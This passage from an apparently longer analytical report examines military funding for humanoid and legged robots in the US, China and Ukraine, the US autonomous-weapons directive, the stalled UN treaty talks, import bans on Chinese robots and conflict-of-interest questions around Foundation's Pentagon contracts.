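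The contracts have also become a political issue, because President Trump's son Eric is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren called them "corruption in plain sight". A company spokesperson replied that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser. The money reportedly came with Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in 2024 (Wilkins, 2026, *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*). If so, the military may have been paying for Boardwalk's work, and the contracts are weak evidence of the military's opinion of Foundation's own robot.

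That robot, the Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall (175 centimetres) and weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). It can carry about 44 pounds (20 kilograms), so it would take ten Phantoms to carry the load the Marines wanted for LS3. According to eWeek, the robot isn't waterproof and its battery doesn't last long enough for extended deployments. Robotics Press says it relies mainly on cameras, which may work badly in smoke, bad weather or poor light. Foundation has promised a Phantom 2 with twice the payload.

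Foundation's evidence from the field is thin. Pathak told CNBC that demonstrations in Ukraine had shown that the robots could pick up supplies in dangerous areas. Wilkins, writing in November, still described them as doing reconnaissance on the front lines. But the journalist who travelled with the team has denied that the robots ever crossed the border. Even if the trials took place as Pathak described, neither eWeek nor Wilkins gives the number of runs, the loads or how often the robots fell, which a reader would need to judge how well they worked.

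In June 2026 Foundation hoped to begin testing its robots with the US military within 12 to 18 months, or in the second half of 2027. Pathak had earlier told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year". The Next Web reports a target of 50,000 robots by 2027, up from 40, with about $21 million in total funding. Foundation has since run short of cash. It missed payroll on 30 October and had still not paid staff two weeks later, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026).

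While its staff were waiting for their pay, Foundation said it was in talks to supply up to 1,000 humanoids for operations in Hamas tunnels in Gaza. Even Chen (2026) reports in *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* that Israel has not confirmed the talks and nobody has signed a contract. An order of 1,000 would be 25 times Foundation's base of 40 robots, a figure given by The Next Web.

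### The Army's humanoid contest

The Army's contest, xTechHumanoid, gives a better view of the wider field because many companies entered. The Army ran it with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a group that has worked on military uses of humanoids since December 2023. Companies sent in five-page proposals in the autumn of 2025. Hepburn gives the planned prizes:

- $25,000 for each of up to ten finalists;
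- $75,000 for each of up to two winners with a complete humanoid;
- $30,000 for each of up to three winners with a component, such as a sensor or a power system.

These add up to at most $490,000. The Army may also give one or more winners a follow-on contract from a fund of up to $1.25 million, but it has no obligation to spend that money.

The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which showed their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. Only one of the five winners had built a complete robot. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) describes this robot, Alex, built by the non-profit Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, as having 29 joints and some protection against bullets or fragments. Its motors use low gearing, the approach that MIT's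 Cheetah helped to establish.

The other four winners make components. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists two power systems, a fingertip sensor that detects pressure and slipping, and software that turns a commander's intentions into specific actions for a robot. The Army had planned for as many as two complete humanoids and three components, but ended up with one humanoid and four components. The judges may have thought only one complete robot deserved a prize, or they may have liked the components more.

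The choice of two power systems is easier to interpret because, according to 商傳媒, the group behind the contest will next work on the power and energy limits that could stop humanoids and other robots from being useful in operations. The people who watched the finalists therefore see power as a main obstacle, which fits the Phantom's weak battery.

The contest did not compare the winners with Foundation's robot, the best-known military humanoid. Foundation probably could not have entered, because the rules excluded companies already under government contract for related work. TechSpot and 商傳媒 describe what the winners built but give no times, fall counts or success rates from Quantico. Without such results, the contest is weak evidence of how well the entries work, though it is a good indication of what the Army wants.

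Accounts of what the Army wants also differ. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) mentions reconnaissance, bomb disposal and logistics. The Reuters investigation in Asharq Al-Awsat adds security, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities. NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*, the event page for the finals, seeks to connect "Humanoid Augmented Warfare" with logistics and manufacturing. A company could enter the contest intending to build a warehouse robot, but the Army was openly looking for robots that might also fight.

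### A humanoid at the aircraft depot

The most recent American award is also the best documented. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026), a company blog post that cites the award notice, reports that the Air Force awarded Asylon $1,999,698 on 1 December 2026 for 18 months of work. Asylon (2026) announced it as a "Multi-Million-Dollar" contract, but the amount is slightly under $2 million.

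The Air Force calls the project "Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management". Asylon will write software that assigns jobs to drones, robot dogs and humanoids at the Warner Robins depot, and Agility will supply its Digit humanoid. The companies have not disclosed how many Digits will take part, which inspection jobs they will do, when they will start or how much of the money goes to Agility. Nexithon concludes that the Air Force is buying the software and that Digit is a component. That is probably right, since the project aims to coordinate several kinds of robot and does not require the humanoid to be a Digit.

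Asylon's drones and robot dogs are already at the depot. Drones photograph the top of an aircraft while a robot dog looks underneath. Singsit (2026), *Asylon wins Phase Three contract for MARIA aircraft inspections*, reports that the depot gave the company another contract in July 2026 to develop, integrate and demonstrate the system. Nexithon puts the contract's value at $2.34 million, a figure that comes from the companies.

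This Phase III award still pays for development, although such awards can pay for finished products. A depot official told South that the project was in a "technology maturation" stage and that company staff visited each month to test radio coverage, battery endurance and software. Contractors operated the robots at first, and Air Force maintainers have mostly watched. Foundation's reported Phase III award is likewise not evidence that any service has adopted the Phantom.

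The depot picked Asylon after a technology showcase in 2025, where it was the only company to demonstrate aerial and ground robots working as one inspection system. Its robots also kept working in bad weather, which the Phantom is not built to do.

Asylon's public claims go further than the goal in its new contract. An executive told South that a full manual inspection of a C-5 Galaxy, a very large transport plane, takes four to six weeks, and that robots and software can cut this to hours or days. The contract's goal is to shorten inspection tasks by up to 50 per cent, which would still leave two weeks of a four-week inspection. The executive may have meant the visual inspection alone, or a later version of the system. The Air Force can check the 50 per cent goal when the contract ends in mid-2028.

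Digit has a longer working record than the other humanoids the US military is paying to try. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers including Toyota's Canadian factories. However, Nexithon counts only one confirmed deployment site and $174,362 of revenue in the first half of 2026. The hours also don't show how often a person had to step in, which the Air Force contract depends on.

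### Adding up the American money

The table separates amounts that appear in official records from ceilings and company statements. It leaves out the $2.34 million contract, which covers robot dogs and drones.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's research contracts | $24 million | company and press figure |
| Part of the above traced by Focal News | $3.22 million | federal spending records |
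| xTechHumanoid prizes | up to $490,000 | ceiling |
| xTechHumanoid follow-on contracts | up to $1.25 million | ceiling, optional |
| Asylon's project with Digit | $1,999,698 | award notice |

The two documented amounts, $3.22 million and just under $2 million, total about $5.2 million. Including the most the Army could spend on the contest raises the total to about $7 million. If the $24 million Foundation claims is correct, the total is about $27.7 million, most of it based on that one company's claim.

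All of these are small sums for the Pentagon. It spent nearly $3 billion on small-business research in fiscal 2023, covering many subjects besides robots, and even the highest total, spread over several years, is less than 1 per cent of that. A comparison with everything the Pentagon spends on autonomous aircraft, ships and vehicles would be more useful, but it requires a budget that lists humanoids separately from other ground robots.

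Robot dogs are almost certainly a bigger military business than humanoids. Even if Ghost Robotics sold many of its roughly 1,000 Vision 60s at half today's price, it would have earned several times the highest total for humanoids from them.

### What Chinese records show

American contracts usually come with a company name and a price. Chinese military notices often have neither. The Reuters review of Chinese records, published in September 2026, describes three notices that concern purchases:

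- In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for a humanoid robot, with installation and training.
- Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology sought a system for humanoid perception and "dexterous operation", which means skilled use of the hands.
- In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for gathering and labelling sensor recordings, including video and radar, that humanoids can learn from.

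Reuters could not find out whether anyone won the two 2025 tenders or which robots the PLA received. Only one of the three has a price, $300,000, so there is no Chinese total to compare with the American one.

The June notice may be the most informative, even though it doesn't involve buying a robot. In it, the PLA asked for information about the ground that humanoids could cross. Engineers train much of the software that controls humanoids on recordings of movement and surroundings, and recordings from a factory floor are little help with rubble or mud. The request suggests that the PLA wants humanoids to move in places where commercial makers have little reason to collect data.

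These notices probably leave out many purchases. Chinese companies shipped about 95 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research estimate cited by Reuters, and a Unitree G1 is cheap enough that a military laboratory could probably buy one without a public tender. But a notice shows only that somebody wanted a robot, and some of the 2025 requests may have ended with a single machine in a university laboratory.

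In August 2025, Chinese researchers at the defence university's test centre in Xi'an modelled, but did not physically test, an assault on a building by troops and six "combat robots" divided between two teams, working floor by floor. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, so the plan did not depend on legs. The researchers based it on equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years, and they did not specify the robots' weapons. Such a model can help an army decide what to ask for, but it can't show that a robot would get up the stairs, because the researchers assumed it could.

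The university had also held a student competition in June 2025 in which robots entered an area "behind enemy lines", mapped it and located targets. In another event, humanoids checked identities, inspected discipline and patrolled military bases. Those guard duties are much closer to what today's robots can do, since a base has paved ground, charging points and people nearby to pick up a robot that falls.

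In August 2026 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco published material on Fuxi, a full-size humanoid that it promotes for sentry duty, patrols, dangerous jobs and reconnaissance in all weathers. Norinco also sells a remote-control system for it. Remote control avoids the hardest technical problem, which is getting a humanoid to decide for itself what to do in an unfamiliar place. The all-weather claim comes from Norinco, which did not answer Reuters' questions.

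Reuters found no armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit, and the experts it consulted doubt that one would be much use yet. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon, said that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute did not think humanoids were practical battlefield systems today but said they "could very well be" in five to ten years. The Xi'an researchers assumed the same period, but neither forecast is based on a published trial.

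### Wheels, tracks and legs

Ukraine has the strongest reason of the three countries to adopt any robot that works. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, reports that Ukraine may have just approved combat humanoids, but costs and technical limits favour much simpler wheeled machines in the short term. It is unclear how much Ukraine will spend on humanoids. Almost all the robots that carry supplies to its troops and bring back the wounded are wheeled or tracked.

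The Pentagon is following Ukraine into wider use of ground robots, according to Croxton (2026), although many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. American wheeled and tracked robots are still further along than humanoids. In xTechOverwatch, another Army contest, twenty companies each won $20,000 and a chance to compete for up to $2 million in prototype funding, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex, the Texas research centre where it took place. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* reports that one entrant, Overland AI, will place its vehicles with units of the 1st Cavalry Division.

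Overland AI praised the contest because soldiers ran the missions, which it said "exposed brittle technology". The company did well and so has reason to praise the method, but the method is sound because engineers who know their robot's weaknesses can avoid them in a demonstration, while soldiers new to the robot usually can't. A separate contest in Germany in March 2026 offered a much larger prize than humanoid makers were competing for at Quantico. Its five winners gained access to a ten-year contract through which US forces can order equipment, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* (2026).

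On open ground, wheeled and tracked vehicles have advantages over humanoids besides saving energy. A low vehicle can carry a heavy load close to the ground, while a humanoid has to hold the load in front of its body and stay balanced. The vehicle also stays upright when its power fails, and it is cheaper, so a unit can abandon it if necessary.

The case for legs is stronger indoors and underground. A wheeled vehicle big enough to carry much will struggle on a narrow staircase, and only a machine with something like hands can open most doors. The Taiwanese researcher Juo-Min Chou's suggested places for humanoids are all of this kind, and Foundation's proposal for Gaza is about tunnels.

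However, concrete and earth block radio signals, so these are the places where a remote operator is most likely to lose contact. The Phantom needs that contact because a person decides where it goes. An army could lay a cable or a chain of radio relays behind the robot, but this takes time and the enemy could cut the link. Software could instead choose the route when the link fails, but this is hard inside a damaged building, and harder still if the robot is armed and somebody has to approve each shot. A humanoid therefore has its clearest advantage over a tracked robot in the places where it would most need to operate without human control.

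Robot dogs avoid part of this problem. They can climb stairs, are more stable on four legs, and will probably stay cheaper than most military humanoids for some years. They usually can't open a door or carry much, but that may not matter for looking around a building before soldiers enter, which is most of what armies have asked legged robots to do so far. Semafor reports that the US military is testing robot dogs for reconnaissance, and eWeek reports that Taiwan is testing armed ones for patrols on remote islands.

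### Who does what

Makers of all these robots use the word "autonomous" freely. The table sets out what software does and what a person does.

| Robot | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom (Foundation) | keeps balance and walks | decides where it goes and, if it is armed, what it shoots |
| Alex (Florida Institute) | shares control with an operator; the division is unclear | shares control |
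| Digit at Warner Robins (planned) | picks a robot for each job and carries the job out | supervises five or more robots |
| Fuxi (Norinco) | unclear | can control it remotely |
| Ukraine's ground robots | little, on most models | steers, usually over a satellite link |

None of the humanoids in the table chooses its own targets, as far as their makers have disclosed. In July 2025 the PLA's official newspaper discussed how humanoids might get permission to fire on a living target after a human had verified the target.

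The Digit project depends most on software. It aims to have one person supervise five robots, but the value of that goal depends on how often the robots need help. If each robot needs twelve minutes of attention an hour, five take up the supervisor's whole hour, and if two need help at once, one has to wait. If each needs two minutes, one person could manage many more than five. Nexithon calls the intervention rate, or how often a person has to step in, the figure needed to make the goal meaningful, and the companies have not published it.

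### Do legged robots keep soldiers out of danger yet?

As far as anyone outside the companies can confirm, humanoids do not take soldiers' place under fire. The only claimed case among these programmes is the Phantom's trip to Ukraine, and the witness who went along contradicts the claim. Alex has performed at a base in Virginia, Digit will work in a hangar, and the PLA's humanoids are in laboratories and competitions. The work at Warner Robins could usefully spare maintainers some climbing and repetitive checks, but those maintainers are not under fire.

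Robot dogs probably replace people in some dangerous work, though on a modest scale. Public agencies already use Spot for bomb disposal, and armed forces have bought most of the Vision 60s. But sales figures don't show whether an army uses its robots or leaves them in a storeroom, as the Marines did with LS3.

Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots are the clearest case. When one takes ammunition forward or brings a wounded soldier back, nobody has to drive that route. Dennis Hong's argument about expendable machines therefore already holds for ground robots in general, but it is still unclear whether legs add any benefit.

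A robot that fails can also put soldiers back in danger. Suppose a unit sends a humanoid with supplies, and each time it fails, soldiers have to make one trip to deliver the load and another to recover the robot. If it fails on three of ten runs, soldiers make six trips instead of ten. If it fails on five, they make ten trips, as many as they would without the robot. A unit that can afford to abandon the robot makes only one trip for each failure, so an unreliable machine still helps if it is cheap. That is a strong argument for Ukraine's simple vehicles over a humanoid that costs as much as a car.

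Armies and makers could settle most of this by publishing a few figures, ideally for a legged robot and a tracked one sent over the same ground:

- how many missions the robot started and how many it finished without help, with the weather and the ground described;
- how often it fell or broke down for each kilometre it covered, and how often it got up by itself;
- how often and for how long a person had to step in;
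- how long the battery lasted with a load, including time spent standing still;
- what happened when the radio link failed;
- how many trips soldiers made to rescue the robot, and how many they avoided.

An army would have good reason to keep some of these secret, since an enemy could learn when the robots are likely to fail. That risk is lower for a contest or an aircraft depot. The Army has just watched nine companies demonstrate their humanoid technology at Quantico and could publish scores without naming the companies. At Warner Robins, Asylon's staff already test battery endurance and radio coverage every month. Those results would come from smooth floors and reliable power, so a robot that did badly would be a poor candidate for a trench, and even a good result would need to be followed by tests in mud.

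## What limits the money and the weapons

Most rules on military robots apply once a robot carries a weapon and an army wants to use it, and the Phantom, Alex and Digit are all still in research or trials. Research contracts therefore put fairly few limits on what the money is for, while weapons face more. However, the Pentagon enforces most of the US weapon rules on itself, and outsiders see little of how it does so.

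### The laws of war

A soldier who attacks through a robot has the same duties as one who attacks in person. Both must aim only at military targets, avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and spare anyone who surrenders. These duties limit how armies fight but not what a university may study, and they hardly affect a humanoid that carries drinking water.

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to check, when they study, develop or buy a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. China is a member. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. In both countries the government judges its own weapons and need not publish the result.

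An armed humanoid might pass such a review quite easily. Lawyers ask whether a weapon causes needless suffering and whether its user can direct it at a particular military target. If a remote operator can see clearly and aims the robot's rifle at one soldier, it does about as well on both questions as a rifle fired by a person on the spot. If software picks the target, the second question becomes much harder, because the software has to recognise surrender and injury.

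### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule specific to robots is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed machines that people operate remotely. It would cover an armed Phantom even if an operator chose every target, but it exempts unarmed platforms, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

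The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and human judgment need not mean manual control. A commander who decides, with due care, to switch on an autonomous weapon in a certain place for a certain time may have exercised enough judgment. The Next Web says the directive requires a human in the loop, which is a common misreading.

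Other requirements are more concrete:

- Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand.
- If the system's behaviour changes, for example because it has learned from new data, testers must evaluate it again.

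The retesting rule could be a heavy burden for a walking robot. Engineers repeatedly retrain the software that keeps a humanoid upright, and a robot that stumbles while aiming a rifle is dangerous even if a person chose the target. Read strictly, the rule would require new tests of the armed robot after each significant change to how it walks.

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and from three again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first decision and the purchasing chief for the second. The directive generally exempts weapons that can fire only at targets an operator has selected, so the robot Sankaet Pathak describes, in which software controls the walking and a person controls the shooting, could avoid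 this review, the toughest check. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in a case of "urgent military need".

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive when the Pentagon reissued it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reports. He added that it does not cover the science and technology stage, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Nearly all the known American military money for humanoids funds work at that stage.

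The directive might still be strict in practice, but outsiders can't tell whether the review panel has rejected several weapons or approved every one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the review or was about to.

By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also tell them about waivers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, that notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, though the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex. The committees get all this information after the decision.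 Congress's main remedy is to refuse money for the weapon in a later budget, by which time troops may already have used it.

### A rulebook under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. His memorandum allowed 90 days for the first update and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may already have changed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that one member of Congress objected to the "compressed" timetable in a letter and doubted that officials had properly studied how the changes might endanger American troops.

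Other decisions suggest that the administration wants looser rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January requiring suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets. But the requirement for human judgement seems to have survived the January memo that worried Human Rights Watch, since the Congressional Research Service in March and Liang in the summer both described it as part of the directive.

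A Senate committee wants to put that requirement into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping it on its own. The committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic used to choose targets, information that investigators would need after a disputed killing.

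NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. The bill also assigns weapons checks to a Pentagon test office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Its sponsors don't oppose the technology, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will become law.

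A change in definitions could matter more for walking robots than any of this. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. A robot dog that carries only a camera is currently exempt from the rules, but under this definition it could be covered as part of the weapon if its video went straight into software that picks targets.

### What China says it will do

China told the UN talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop after launch and that kill regardless of the circumstances. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so such a ban would leave China free to use almost anything it is likely to build, including a robot that chooses its own targets but has an off switch.

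A July 2025 article in the PLA's official newspaper discussed letting humanoids fire on a living target after a person had verified it. That would be a stricter standard than Directive 3000.09, which allows a weapon to attack without a check on each target. But the article is not binding, and "verified" could mean a careful look through the robot's camera or a quick tap on a list that software has drawn up. A quick tap would do little to protect a person with raised hands if the operator had forty other targets to approve that minute.

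China has no publicly known equivalent of the American directive, with its tests, named officials and reports to a legislature, so outsiders have to judge its policy from what the PLA shows. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) describes a state television video from drills with Cambodia in which a robot dog carried and fired an automatic rifle. The military's spokesman said the robot could perform many tasks autonomously, but he may have meant only that it walked by itself. Viewers cannot tell from the video whether a person triggered the shots.

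### How the UN talks ended

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so in practice one determined member can block a decision. A conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what would follow more than ten years of talks, and early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028.

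*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the final night. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty agreed to replace "protocol", which would have meant a binding agreement, with "instrument", which might be binding in part. The text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m., but both were gone by 3:30.

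The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States had preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. A year earlier, 156 states had voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five had voted against.

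The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted it. The lost word probably matters less than it seemed that night, because the United States or Russia could have vetoed the final text in 2028 even with a mandate to negotiate. Treaty supporters did lose a public commitment that would have made a later veto more embarrassing.

Løvold concludes that states serious about the matter will have to go elsewhere. They did so for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, and Ukraine moved to leave it in 2025 during the war with Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could still shame states that stay out and guide arms makers in its member states. But the three countries now funding humanoids meant for war would probably be among the last to accept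 it.

### Rules about where a robot comes from

American officials have acted faster against foreign robots than against armed ones. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company, on the grounds that it contributes to China's defence industry. Martina explains that the listing is not a sanction, though it limits the US military's future use of the company's technology. In July the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs.

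Neither measure depends on what a robot is for. A new inspection robot built in Switzerland would fall under the import ban, while an American robot dog with a gun on its back would not. The ban doesn't stop the PLA from buying Unitree's robots, and Americans can presumably still buy the Go2, since the ban applies to future models.

Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) describes how RoboStore, Unitree's main North American distributor, is adapting to the ban. RoboStore has sold more than 1,500 robots to customers including over 150 universities, and it now plans to build its own on Long Island, New York. Robots built there should comply with the ban for both university and military buyers.

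The measures address security risks. A foreign company could use a robot's cameras to spy or its software updates to disable it, and an army that depends on an enemy's factories can't replace its losses. The FCC described its ban as protection from foreign threats. But a rule that moves production from Hangzhou to New York does not reduce the number of armed robots.

Import restrictions aimed at a foreign army's supplier may raise costs for American laboratories. At George Mason University, the roboticist Xuesu Xiao has four Unitree robot dogs that cost about $15,000 each, according to Understanding AI, so the four together cost less than one Spot. If the next generation of cheap robots can't enter the country, laboratories like Xiao's will need larger grants, and some will look to the Pentagon for them, which could make American researchers a little more dependent on military funding.

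The ban could even hamper US military suppliers. Ghost Robotics is exploring production in Taiwan, Martina reports. Unless the FCC makes an exception, the ban would cover a new model built there because it would be foreign-made.

### The 2022 promise and what happened next

Unitree signed the open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots in October 2022. In September 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 robot dog for a remote-firing exercise. The US Army's waiver that month to buy two Go2s gives no sign of a plan to arm them. Chinese state television has since shown Go2s alongside Chinese troops, and a modified robot from Unitree's larger B1 series firing a mounted assault rifle. The modified B1-series robot may be the one in the Cambodian drills, although Shane does not name its maker.

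These events show that the letter did not keep weapons off a signer's robots. Whether Unitree broke its promises depends on the company's own conduct. There is no public evidence that it fitted either weapon, but it also promised, without conditions, not to support others in doing so. Unitree broke that promise if its staff trained the Chinese unit, repaired the armed robot or adapted its software, but only the company's service records or a witness could show this.

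The signers also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". Unitree can reasonably say it didn't know about the Marines, since anyone could buy a Go1 without explaining why. That defence is much weaker for the PLA after the rifle appeared on national television. Unitree could then have objected publicly, asked its dealers how the army got the robot, or refused to supply that unit again. In the public statements Martina describes, Unitree has said its products are for civilian use. It did not answer Reuters' questions. A Chinese company that criticised the PLA would take a serious risk, which helps explain the silence. That risk also makes such a promise less useful when the customer most likely to break the rules is the company's own government.

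American lawmakers reacted to the Chinese footage but not to the Marines' test in September 2023, when American troops armed a robot dog from a Chinese maker. In June 2024 the House of Representatives agreed, without objection, to demand a Pentagon study of the threat from China's "rifle-toting robot dogs".

Agility's part in the Air Force contract does not break the promise it made in the letter, which allows aircraft inspection. But Asylon, which holds the contract and will run the system Digit works in, has not signed the letter or made a similar promise. Agility can still refuse if someone asks it to adapt Digit as a weapon, though no such request is publicly known.

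The Pentagon has shown how it may treat a supplier that refuses. In February and March 2026, Liang reports, it took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an American AI company that had rejected contract changes removing its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Military orders are still a small part of business for most robot makers that signed the letter, so they lose little by refusing. A company that depended on such orders would find refusing much harder.

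### Who gets paid

Rules on weapons don't determine which company wins a contract. Eric Trump, who has invested in Foundation and advises it, promoted its Pentagon contracts on Fox Business. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who considers the contracts corrupt, asked, "Is the Pentagon a cash machine for Trump's kids?"

The company answers that he invested before he became an adviser. That does not settle whether any official favoured Foundation because of him. He gains if contracts make the company more valuable, whichever role came first.

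American law does little to stop a president's family from having a financial stake in military spending. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or a child under 18. It does not cover the president, and an adult son's investments don't count. Foundation's contracts could be legal and still give the president's family a stake in how much the military spends on humanoids.

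The dates of the awards are better evidence than guesses about anyone's intentions. According to The Next Web, some of the contracts came to Foundation when it bought Boardwalk, including an Air Force research award of about $1.8 million. If that award is among the four that Focal News traced, it makes up more than half of their value. Foundation bought Boardwalk in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, so an official who chose Boardwalk for that award had no obvious reason to please Trump's son. Warren's charge is stronger against any award or extension made since January 2025.

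One of Foundation's awards is reportedly an SBIR Phase III award, which doesn't require a new competition, so an auditor may have no competing bids to compare. The Pentagon could address much of the suspicion by publishing the date of each award, the reason for choosing the company and the office that recommended it.

Contracting officers also have to consider a company's integrity and business ethics, and Foundation's record would be a reason for care even without the Trump family's connection to the firm. The Next Web reports that Foundation's fundraising material in 2024 claimed that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied both claims, and Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the material existed.

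### One contract, rule by rule

Suppose a small American company wins an Army research contract for a humanoid that carries ammunition up stairs. The robot works, and the Army decides it should also carry a rifle, with a remote operator choosing each target. Radio links keep failing inside buildings, so the Army wants software that can choose targets when the operator loses contact. The table shows how the American rules, as they stood in the 2023 directive, apply at each stage of the project.

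| Stage | What applies | Could it stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the contract | small-business rules, conflict-of-interest law | only by disqualifying the company or an official |
| Building the unarmed robot | limits on Chinese robots and technology | only if it relies on a maker such as Unitree |
| Experimental firing | weapon safety rules, but not Directive 3000.09 | it could delay a test |
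| Issuing the remotely fired version | legal review, realistic testing | yes, if the robot fails |
| Adding software that picks targets | new tests, approval by senior officials | yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the approval |
| Fighting | laws of war | no, but courts can punish crimes |

During the first two stages, the Army official who chooses projects and the members of Congress who vote on the budget have more power over the robot than any weapons rule does, because they can refuse to fund it. But ammunition is an ordinary load, and nobody has yet proposed that the robot carry a gun, so an official would have to raise that possibility unprompted.

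A private promise could stop the company at the third stage. If it had signed the 2022 letter, it would have to refuse to fit the rifle or help anyone else do so. But the Army could still buy the unarmed robot and arm it itself, as the Marines did with the Go1. A sales contract like Boston Dynamics' would let the company disable the robot or sue, though few small firms would do either to their largest customer.

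Testing is the most useful check on the remotely fired version. If the robot often falls over or its video freezes, testers should reject it under the requirement for realistic trials, whatever they think of armed robots in principle. A robot that passed would meet every American rule described in the directive without needing the extra approval of the three senior officials.

The last request changes the robot's legal category but not its appearance. Once its software can choose a target that no operator has selected, the robot becomes an autonomous weapon, and the senior officials have to approve both its development and its use. They could refuse, and the treaty that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want would require them to, because the targets are people. Without such a treaty, they can approve the software if they judge that it meets the directive's standards, or the deputy secretary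 can cite urgent need and waive their review. The defence committees should learn of a waiver within 30 days, and of an ordinary approval from that year's report on autonomous weapons.

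## How police and border agencies use walking robots

The Pentagon's directive covers weapons for the armed forces. When a police force or border agency buys a robot dog, the limits come from ordinary policing law, the maker's contract and any policy the agency writes for itself. Civil-liberties groups fear that these limits are too weak to prevent repression, while police departments point to rescued hostages and inspected bombs. A general verdict on "police robots" can't settle this, because one robot could do both kinds of work in the same week. Four questions help to judge a particular use:

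- **Whom do officers use the robot against?** It could be one man holding a hostage, or everybody who lives in a block of flats.
- **For what act?** He may have fired a gun, or he may only have joined a march or slept in a park.
- **Under which rule?** A law or published policy may cover the use in advance, or officers may decide on the spot.
- **With what remedy?** Somebody wrongly searched or frightened may be able to find out who sent the robot, complain and win in court, or may have nowhere to go.

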